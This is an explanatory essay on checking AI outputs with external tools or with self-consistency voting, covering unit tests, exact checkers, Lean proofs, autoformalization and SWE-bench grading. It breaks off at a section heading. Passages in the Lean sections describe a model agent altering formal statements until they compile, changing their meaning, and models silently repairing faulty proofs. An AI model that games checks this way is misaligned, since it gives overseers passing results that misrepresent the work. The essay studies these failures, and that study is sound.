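# Checking AI outputs with external tools or with self-consistency, and when each is adequate

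## What it means to check an AI's answer by tool or by agreement

Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so people who rely on a model's answer need a way to check it. One common way is to check the answer with something outside the model, such as a compiler, a set of tests or a database. Another is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. The two methods give different evidence, as a coding request and a factual question show.

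One of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that sorts the shared elements but then, in its last line, converts them to a set, a data type that does not keep their order. The program gives the expected output on all three of the benchmark's test inputs but fails when given the list [6, 8, 1] twice. The tests had established only that it was right on three pairs of lists. To check by agreement instead, one could ask for twenty programs, run them all on the same pair of lists and compare the outputs, without knowing the correct one. This would make the faulty programs stand out if only a few contained the mistake, but it would select a faulty program if most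 of them did.

The factual question comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew the date. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but the true date is in autumn. A program that checks whether dates are valid would accept all three, since each is a real day in the requested format. Looking up the birthday in a reliable record, if one exists, would show that all three are wrong. Comparing the answers with each other requires no record, and shows that at least two are wrong because all three differ.

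Agreement on a wrong answer is also easy to find. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word has only one. So at least five of the ten answers agreed on the same wrong number. A one-line program that counts letters would give the right answer.

### External checks and their errors

An external check tests an output using something other than the model's own samples. An oracle is a procedure that determines whether an output is correct. An exact oracle is always right about the stated requirement, while a partial oracle tests only part of it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the proof checker as its example of a verifier that never passes a wrong answer, and unit tests (small tests of single functions) as an example of an imperfect one. When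 Liu and colleagues enlarged HumanEval's test suite from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764, the larger suite caught errors that the original had missed, and the models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent, depending on how many attempts each model had.

Every check enforces all or part of a specification, which states what a correct output must do. Even an exact oracle doesn't protect against mistakes in the specification. HumanEval's problem descriptions, for example, often don't specify which inputs can occur or how the function should treat exceptional ones, and some of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong.

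A check can err by passing a wrong output (a false accept) or failing a correct one (a false reject). *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of executable checks that models write to verify AI agents' work, uses the same terms and separates both errors from cases where the check returns no valid verdict. This separation matters because a system that treats a missing verdict as a pass will accept an output whenever the checker crashes.

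### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers met these difficulties decades before language models. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program behaves correctly on a given input. Researchers have become much better at generating test inputs automatically, but each input still needs an expected result, which often only a person can supply. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They note that test oracles cannot in general be both.

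In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place", which are especially hard to check because nobody already knows the right output. She and Davis had proposed testing such programs with a pseudo-oracle, a second program for the same task that another team writes independently or in another programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong. If they match, that is evidence for both, as long as the two teams do not tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's experiment later undermined that assumption.

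Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use a similar idea called N-version programming. They run k programs, each written independently by a different team, and accept the most frequent output if at least t of the programs produce it. Self-consistency applies the same rule to k samples from one model. This is far cheaper than hiring k teams, but it loses the independent authorship that the original argument for voting relied on.

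### Self-consistency, step by step

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, for questions where a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the reasoning to vary. Wang and colleagues drew 40 outputs per question.
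2. Extract the final answer from each output, for example whatever follows the words "The answer is", and set the reasoning aside.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Count. The largest group supplies the answer, and its share of the samples measures the agreement.

Suppose ten sampled answers to a word problem give 26 four times, 18 three times, "$18.00" twice and 14 once. Counting each written form separately picks 26, but grouping 18 with "$18.00" makes 18 the winner with five votes. Researchers in this field usually call this a majority vote, although the most frequent answer wins even without more than half of the samples.

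The method applies only where answers can be grouped. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares mathematical answers by symbolic equality and multiple-choice answers by letter, both of which are easy to automate. Names and sentences are harder to group because a program that compares strings will count "Pasek and Paul" and "Pasek & Paul" as two answers. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and said that extending it to open-ended text would require a good measure of whether two texts agree.

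Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. This held well enough on the arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks of 2022 for voting to raise accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes self-consistency as "a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution". Because the samples all come from the same model, a systematic bias can lead them to repeat the same false conclusion, and counting more samples cannot reveal the error.

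### Choosing an answer and accepting one

People use checks either to choose the best of several candidate answers or to decide whether to accept an answer at all. These uses are easy to confuse. A procedure that only chooses always returns an answer, even if every candidate is wrong, while one that can reject answers may leave the user with none.

Choosing depends first on answer availability, meaning whether the correct answer appears among the samples, but availability is not enough. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that when the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, the correct answer appeared among the samples for 98% of problems, but the majority vote was correct on only about 43%.

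In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models as agents that searched for and retrieved documents to answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Mehta used the same runs to compare a single run with a majority vote over three runs, and with a rule that gives an answer only when all three runs agree.

| Model | Single run correct | Vote of three correct | Correct when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
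|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For GPT-5, voting raised accuracy by half a percentage point, while requiring unanimity raised it by more than eight points on the answers it let through. Of 200 questions, the voted answer was right on about 160 and wrong on about 40. The unanimity rule let through about 97 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones, so it withheld about 27 errors and 63 correct answers. Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to early wrong steps that commit an agent to a wrong path and recur from run to run. Gemini 3 Pro gained almost nothing from either method, so filtering does not always have an advantage over voting.

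A majority vote can also choose well and still give no usable ground for accepting its choice. *SCOPE* (2026) studies models that judge which of two answers is better. A majority vote over five sampled judgments raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points over a method with two deterministic passes. Yet in five of six settings, the size of the majority separated right judgments from wrong ones no better than chance. With two options and five votes, the majority can only be three, four or five, so its size is a coarse signal in any case. Choosing an answer and deciding whether to accept it therefore need separate measurements.

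### The acceptance formula

One formula describes acceptance for tools and for agreement alike. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct before any check. Let a be the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. These are the true positive rate and the false positive rate of statistics, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines them for verifiers in the same way. An accepted output is then correct with probability

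pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are correct and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted, whether correct or wrong. If p = 0.5, a = 0.95 and f = 0.10, then out of 1,000 outputs, the check accepts 475 of the 500 correct ones and 50 of the 500 wrong ones. About 90% of the 525 accepted outputs are therefore correct.

The same check gives much less assurance on harder work, where fewer outputs are correct. If only one output in ten is correct, the check accepts 95 right outputs and 90 wrong ones per thousand, so an accepted output has about a 51% chance of being correct. If nine in ten are correct, that chance is nearly 99%. In both cases, acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/f, here 9.5. Only an exact oracle, with f = 0, makes acceptance conclusive whatever the value of p.

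Iyengar calls the result of the formula a precision ceiling, because further sampling cannot raise it. Suppose a system draws N independent samples on a task and submits one of those that pass. With the numbers above, it submits a correct answer 47.5% of the time with one sample, 70% with two and 88% with five. As N grows, the rate approaches 90.5% but cannot exceed it, because extra samples only raise the chance that at least one answer passes, and a passing answer is still correct 90.5% of the time.

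For agreement, the check is a rule such as "accept if all three runs agree", and it has its own a and f. Mehta's figures for GPT-5 imply that requiring unanimity accepted about 61% of the right answers (a) and 33% of the wrong ones (f). A wrong answer passes this check only when all the runs make the same error. Liu compared four different models instead of repeated runs of one, and found that all four agreed on the same wrong answer for under 1% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but for 14% in MMLU-Pro, a broad ten-option test.

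Both a and f depend on which outputs the tool checks. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, for HumanEval's original tests across 17 models, counting a program as correct if it passed the enlarged suite. The value of f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found on the same benchmark that a passing program is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. Both results fit the formula, because it also includes how often each model is right. If, for illustration, the weak model is right 5% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program, then the measured values of f give a passing program a 78% chance of being correct for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

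A second opinion helps only if it raises a/f, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly drawn language-model judge with the majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the majority vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so a/f fell slightly. The eight extra calls didn't help because many of the wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the majority vote accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so the extra calls were worth the expense.

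### What makes a check adequate

A check is adequate when it makes the chance that an accepted answer is wrong low enough for the use, without rejecting too many good answers or using too much computation. How low that chance must be depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues value a correct accepted program at 1, a wrong accepted program at −c, and no program at 0. If an accepted program is correct with probability q, accepting it has positive expected value when q exceeds c/(1 + c). The 90% check above therefore meets this condition as long as a wrong program does less than about 9.5 times as much harm as a correct program does good. The harm may well be greater for code in which a bug opens a security hole, and the same check is then inadequate.

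In their experiments on HumanEval, with c from 0 to 8, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, with a low p, and a late pass on them is more often a false accept. For a weak model with c above 1, the best number of attempts was sometimes zero.

In Mehta's experiment, three runs cost three times as much as one, or between 3 and 15 cents per question. Checking can also reject good answers, and how much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Iyengar examined an agent that repairs real software faults, with a language model estimating whether each repair was sound. With a single attempt per fault, discarding every repair that scored below 0.5 cut the share of faults solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it removed good repairs and nothing replaced them. With more attempts, another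 repair could replace a rejected one, and filtering began to help. The best plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

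## Exact checkers for puzzles, plans and formal proofs

On some tasks, a checker can reduce the rate of false accepts to zero. Number puzzles, graph colouring and simple planning problems have rules short enough to write out in full as code, so a program can decide whether an answer is right. A proof checker can check mathematical proofs just as exactly, including those that AI systems write. However, it checks them against a formal statement that a person or a model had to write first, and that statement may not mean what its author intended.

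### Checking puzzles, colourings and plans

In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets to make 24, using each number once. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, one answer is 8 / (3 − 8/3). A checker needs to confirm that the expression follows these rules and then calculate whether it equals 24.

1. List the numbers in the expression and compare them with the given ones. The expression contains 8, 3, 8 and 3, which match.
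2. Work out the value. Since 3 − 8/3 is 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24, the expression passes.

These are all the rules of the game, so an expression is correct exactly when it passes both steps. Careless code can still give wrong results. Without the first step, the program would accept 12 + 12. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds fractions and gives about 23.99999999999999 for the expression above, so a program that compares that value with 24 would reject a correct answer. Using exact fractions avoids this problem. Countdown is the same puzzle with a different target each time, so the same two steps check its answers.

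In graph colouring, some points in a set are joined by lines, and the task is to give each point one of n colours so that no two joined points share a colour. The checker goes through the lines one at a time and compares the colours at the two ends. Ten points and four colours allow 1,048,576 possible colourings, but if the lines can be drawn without crossing, the checker has at most 24 lines to go through. Checking a colouring can therefore be easy even when finding a valid one is hard.

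A block-stacking plan is a list of actions, such as picking up a block or putting it on another. Each action has preconditions. For example, a block can be picked up only if nothing is on top of it. The checker starts from the initial arrangement. For each action, it tests the preconditions and then updates the arrangement. After the last action, it compares the result with the goal.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

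If checking is much easier than solving, a model might be able to check its own answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their numbers are dated. The test covered 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24, graph colouring, the block-stacking task Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the actions and objects.

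In the self-criticism condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a second prompt asked the same model to check it. If the model approved, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the criticism and all earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. Stechly and colleagues then replaced the self-criticism with a sound external checker and varied how much it reported, from a bare "wrong" to a list of every error. In another condition, they repeated the original prompt, without criticism or history, until the checker accepted an answer. For comparison, they took the most common of 15 answers.

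| Task | Single answer | Self-criticism | Checker reports only "wrong" | Checker reports first error | Same prompt up to 15 times, with checker | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

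Self-criticism lowered the success rate on three of the four tasks. A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts shows why. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. Its acceptance rate was therefore about 4% for correct colourings (a) and about 7% for wrong ones (f), so a colouring it approved was less likely to be correct than one nobody had checked. Its verdicts on the Game of 24 were much better, with a at 79% and f at 10%. But if only 5% of answers are correct before checking, an approved answer still has less than a one in three chance of being right.

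Self-criticism asks the model to judge a single answer, while voting picks the most common of several, so either can fail without the other. Here voting failed to help. It scored within two points of a single answer, a difference that chance could explain with 100 problems per task. This is probably partly because these tasks have many correct answers. Renaming the colours turns one valid four-colouring into 24 valid ones, and a vote that counts them separately splits the support for a correct solution.

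The external checker helped on every task, but on three of them the content of its feedback hardly mattered. Resending the same prompt worked about as well as explaining the error, and with 25 tries it worked better. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, which fits the other three tasks better than Blocksworld.

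### Voting on Countdown

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, measured how often a majority vote chooses a wrong answer when a right one is available. Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open reasoning model, on four-number Countdown puzzles until further reinforcement learning stopped helping, then drew 32 answers per puzzle. Korman kept the 3,483 puzzles whose samples included both right and wrong answers, since the method of choosing makes no difference on the rest. The majority vote was wrong on 24.7% of them, while picking a sample at random would have been wrong on 43.9%.

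Almost all of the vote's errors were on puzzles where only a minority of the 32 samples were correct. The vote was still right on 38.8% of these puzzles, because a correct answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers are split. When most samples were correct, the vote was right 99.1% of the time. A vote is therefore least useful on the puzzles the model most often gets wrong.

Korman also trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. Using it to score candidates cut the error from 24.7% to 3.1%. The two-step check described above would cut it to zero, because each of these puzzles had at least one correct sample. On the roughly 10% of test puzzles where none of the 32 samples was correct, the exact check would return nothing.

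Both experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, and a stronger model would solve more of these puzzles with any method. But whatever the model, an exact checker will do at least as well as a vote on the same samples, because it finds a correct answer whenever the samples contain one.

### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks whether a finished proof establishes a given statement. *Lean*, a presentation on the website of Leonardo de Moura, one of Lean's creators, uses the example of proving that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. A proof that supplies k = 1 is accepted, because the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If the proof supplies k = 2, the sum is 5 and the kernel rejects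 it.

Longer proofs work the same way, but mathematicians seldom write every step by hand. They call search programs, known as tactics, or ask a language model. Neither has to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of what produced it. If the kernel rejects a proof, that proof does not work, but the theorem may still be true.

A checker's acceptance of a proof settles the theorem if a few other conditions hold. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) set out most of these conditions in *ProofVMM*, a scheme for auditing Lean projects.

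- The proof contains no placeholders. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for any missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning.
- The proof uses only the standard axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean takes without proof. There are three of these, and a command prints every axiom that a theorem depends on. Anyone can declare a further axiom, including one that simply assumes the conclusion.
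- The proof does not take the result of compiled code on trust. A tactic called native_decide does this to save time, and a user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.
- The kernel has no bug that lets a false proof through. Independently written checkers can test the same proof again, which makes an undetected bug much less likely to matter.
- The formal statement, together with every definition it uses, means what the reader thinks it means.

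A computer can help with the first four, but the last is usually up to people, and Lean's conventions make it harder than it looks. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so x/0 is defined as 0, and so is the square root of a negative number. While working on a research problem under Mickus's direction, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 12 to the power 1/7. Lean treated 1/7 as division of whole numbers, which gives 0, so the expression became 12 to the power 0, or 1, without raising an error.

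### One theorem in three formal versions

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates the problem with a theorem from first-year analysis, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. The paper gives three Lean versions of the theorem, and Lean accepts all three as well formed. In the table, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is continuous on K.

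| Version | Formal statement in words | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Yes |
| Non-emptiness left out | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | No |
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, trivially |

The second version is false because it fails on the empty set. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no x. Nobody can prove this version, and Lean would accept a proof of its negation that uses the empty set as the counterexample. The checker therefore exposes the mistake, but only once somebody tries to prove the statement.

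The third version is trivially true, because for any y we can choose x = y, and f(y) ≤ f(y) holds. The kernel accepts this one-line proof. The statement is true even of f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where f has no maximum. An attentive reader might notice that the proof never uses compactness or continuity, but the kernel does not check for that.

If a translation error makes a statement false, generally nobody can complete the proof, which reveals the error. But if the statement is still true and has only become weaker, trivial or about something else, the result is a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Incomplete software specifications cause the same kind of problem.

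### How often formal statements are unfaithful

Autoformalization is the translation of mathematical prose into a formal language, and a formal statement is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked several systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. For the two newest models tested, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. They then had the rejected translations reviewed to separate real errors from mistakes by the judges.

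| System | Compiled | Accepted | Share of compiled translations found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.4% |

The last column gives lower bounds, since it counts only errors among the rejected translations. The 27% comes from three human reviewers, who by majority vote judged 54 of the agent's 67 rejected translations unfaithful. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the other systems' translations, including some of Claude Opus 5.5's own. When Zhang and colleagues tested this procedure on translations that people had labelled, it missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Even so, the fall from 27% to around 1% is too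 large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

Specialised translators from 2025 did much worse. Kimina-Autoformalizer produced translations that compiled but contained a real error for 20.3% of the statements. The judges accepted at most 13.8% for any of these specialised translators, so more of Kimina-Autoformalizer's compiled translations were wrong than right. Mohammad and Sheikh report a rate between these extremes, finding that 19.4% of the statements from an unnamed translator differed in meaning from the source.

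The GPT-5.2 agent made more errors than plain GPT-5.2 partly because it could read Lean's error messages and try again. Adding that one tool raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until it compiles will sometimes succeed by changing its meaning. Developers create the same pressure when they use a proof checker's verdict as a training signal.

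Adding judges to such a loop does not remove the risk. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, proved that repeated revision can turn a correct translation into a wrong one only after a check has wrongly rejected it. In their experiments, a rule that prioritized progress with the prover kept revisions even when the judges had flagged changes in meaning.

### Judging faithfulness

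If a trusted formal version of a theorem exists, a program can compare a new version with it. Usually the only standard is a sentence in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve for every input. This worst-case result does not mean that ordinary sentences are hard to translate, but it rules out a faithfulness checker that is as exact as the kernel.

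Human reading is the usual standard for checking translations, but it is unreliable on details. Zhang and colleagues had three people independently grade a random sample of translations, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. On a harder set, which GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs agreed on only 70% to 75%. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Its translation was false because Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the two model judges gave it 6 and 10.

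Another method is to translate the formal statement back into prose and compare it with the original. Mohammad and Sheikh compared this method with other checks on a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of prose and Lean statements, many of which they had altered by fixed rules, such as dropping a condition. They set each method to wrongly flag about 3% of the faithful statements, or 2% for the first method.

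| Method | Altered statements caught |
|---|---|
| Lean finds the statement ill-formed | 11.4% |
| Automatic search finds no proof | 41.2% |
| Translation back into prose | 58.9% |
| One language model as judge | 63.3% |
| Lean tests consequences of the statement | 89.6% |

The 41.2% for proof search is consistent with the three versions of the maximum theorem, since proof search catches many alterations that make a statement false but misses those that leave it provable. Mohammad and Sheikh's own method, the last one tested, asks a language model for claims that should or should not follow from the prose, then uses Lean to test whether they follow from the formal statement. For the third version of the theorem, one such claim could be that a particular continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. The benchmark favours this method somewhat, because the method's test claims target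 the same four kinds of error that the fixed rules introduced. On 384 translations written by a model, the method still agreed with experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and better than a model judge did.

Several models can also vote on whether a translation is faithful. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models as judges on 800 problems, each with one faithful statement and four that differed from it by a few characters. Used alone, the judges accepted 8.3% and 9.5% of the unfaithful statements and rejected 32% and 26% of the faithful ones. Requiring both to approve lowered the share of unfaithful statements accepted to 5.8% but raised the share of faithful statements rejected to 40%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, both would have accepted only about 0.8% of the unfaithful statements. The actual rate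 was seven times higher because most of the unfaithful statements accepted by one judge were also accepted by the other. Zhang and colleagues found a similar overlap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini approved 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 approved, so the second judge added little.

Their two-judge rule was nonetheless a fairly good filter. On a random sample of 59 translations by Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, it agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 54. Its acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only 10 of the 13 rejections.

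Rejections become even less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, the figure is 8%. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly low rate for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, where the review confirmed only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors. In one case, GPT-5.2 graded essentially identical translations by the two models at 10 and 2. For nine pairs that it graded differently, Lean proofs showed that the two statements were equivalent.

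Newer judges err in different directions. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a tool that matches papers to Lean code, in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as fully formalised were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol passed no weakened statement but recognised only 52.4% of the faithful ones. A person therefore needs to reread what a judge like Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts and what a judge like GPT-6 Sol rejects.

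### Two machine-checked theorems of 2026

How much a reader has to confirm depends on the theorem. The timeline kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026. That theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so its formal statement is easy to read. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to read because it concerns the zeta function, which takes several layers of definitions to build. The hypothesis is that all of the function's zeros, except the known ones at the negative even numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane.

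In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, of about 17.4 million lines. Nobody had to read all of it to check it. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, Lean FRO and the wider community ran independent checkers over the whole proof, and used programs to confirm that the theorem it proves, with all its definitions, is the one that Mathlib calls the Riemann hypothesis. One of these programs, Comparator, takes a trusted file with placeholders for the missing proofs and checks that a submission validly fills them in, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, another presentation on de Moura's website.

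The remaining question was whether Mathlib's version is faithful. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had published the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody had shaped it to suit the proof. The project also proved established results about the zeta function and related functions, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That work would probably have exposed a serious mistake in the definitions.

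Projects without such a statement need more care. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten related goals about multiplying large whole numbers faster on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI systems work together on Lean proofs. Of the five goals the platform marked as proved, three had proofs of the full claim and two had proofs only of special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session on one of the open goals, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none made progress toward the goal. One person did the auditing, so others might judge some of these results differently.

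Even when a formal statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the accompanying paper may be wrong. OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and it published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they found that the two proofs differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean proof sums a different series, so its corresponding results need m + 5 derivatives and are therefore weaker. The two proofs also use different formulas and arguments for a later bound on the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof cannot show that the paper is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

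They give a small example of how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

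This kind of silent repair is common. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested seven models with 2,637 small edits to written theorems and proofs, such as changing "2x = 14" to "2x = 16". When the edit was in the proof, the models often restored the original instead of carrying the change into their Lean translation. This helps someone who only wants a valid proof, but it hides the errors that someone checking the written proof wants to find.

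Bastounis and colleagues point out that even after the Lean proof is translated back into prose, somebody has to check the translation and compare its reasoning with the paper's. The Lean code proves the estimate only with five derivatives, so a mathematician who wants to use the paper's four-derivative version elsewhere has to verify it separately.

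## Test suites for software repair

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid because someone has stated the theorem formally. Few people write such a complete specification for ordinary software. A bug report is usually a few sentences of prose, and developers check a repair with a compiler, a type checker and a suite of tests, each of which covers only part of what the program should do. Much of the evidence on how well tests work for AI-written repairs comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Audits of it have found wrong repairs that pass the tests and correct ones that fail them.

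### What compilers, type checkers and tests establish

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. It also checks that the code follows the language's grammar and, in most compiled languages, that it defines every name it uses. Many compilers include a type checker, which works out what kind of value each expression can have, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and rejects operations that don't fit, like dividing a word by 2.

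A type checker analyzes a program without running it, so its result applies to every possible input. But it only checks properties that the types express. If a function should return the larger of two whole numbers but returns the smaller one, the type checker accepts it because the result is still a whole number. It can also reject a program that would never fail, for example because the line with the type error never runs.

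Python, the language of the original SWE-bench tasks, checks less than this before running a program. It checks the grammar, but a type error appears only when the program reaches the faulty line. Developers can add type annotations and run a separate checker, but by default it checks little of the code that lacks annotations.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the function above, the inputs 3 and 5 reveal the mistake, because the function returns 3 and the test expects 5. The inputs 4 and 4 do not reveal it. A test can therefore check behaviour that types do not express, but only on the chosen inputs. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, calls a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) "plausible" if it passes a given test suite, and "correct" only if it behaves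 as intended wherever the program is meant to work.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. Their solution consists of a fix, called the gold patch, and usually new tests. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch without seeing the tests. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests.

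- Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check whether the model has resolved the issue.
- Tests in the second set pass both before and after the gold patch. They check whether the model has broken something else.

A patch counts as a success only if every test passes. Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the result, SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that AI companies widely used to report progress.

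The grader also has to read the test results correctly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the program that extracts test names from the log often failed when an entry ran over two lines. In one task from the web framework Django, it mistook the description "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting them exposed 79 faulty patches that the grader had counted as successes.

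### Wrong patches that pass

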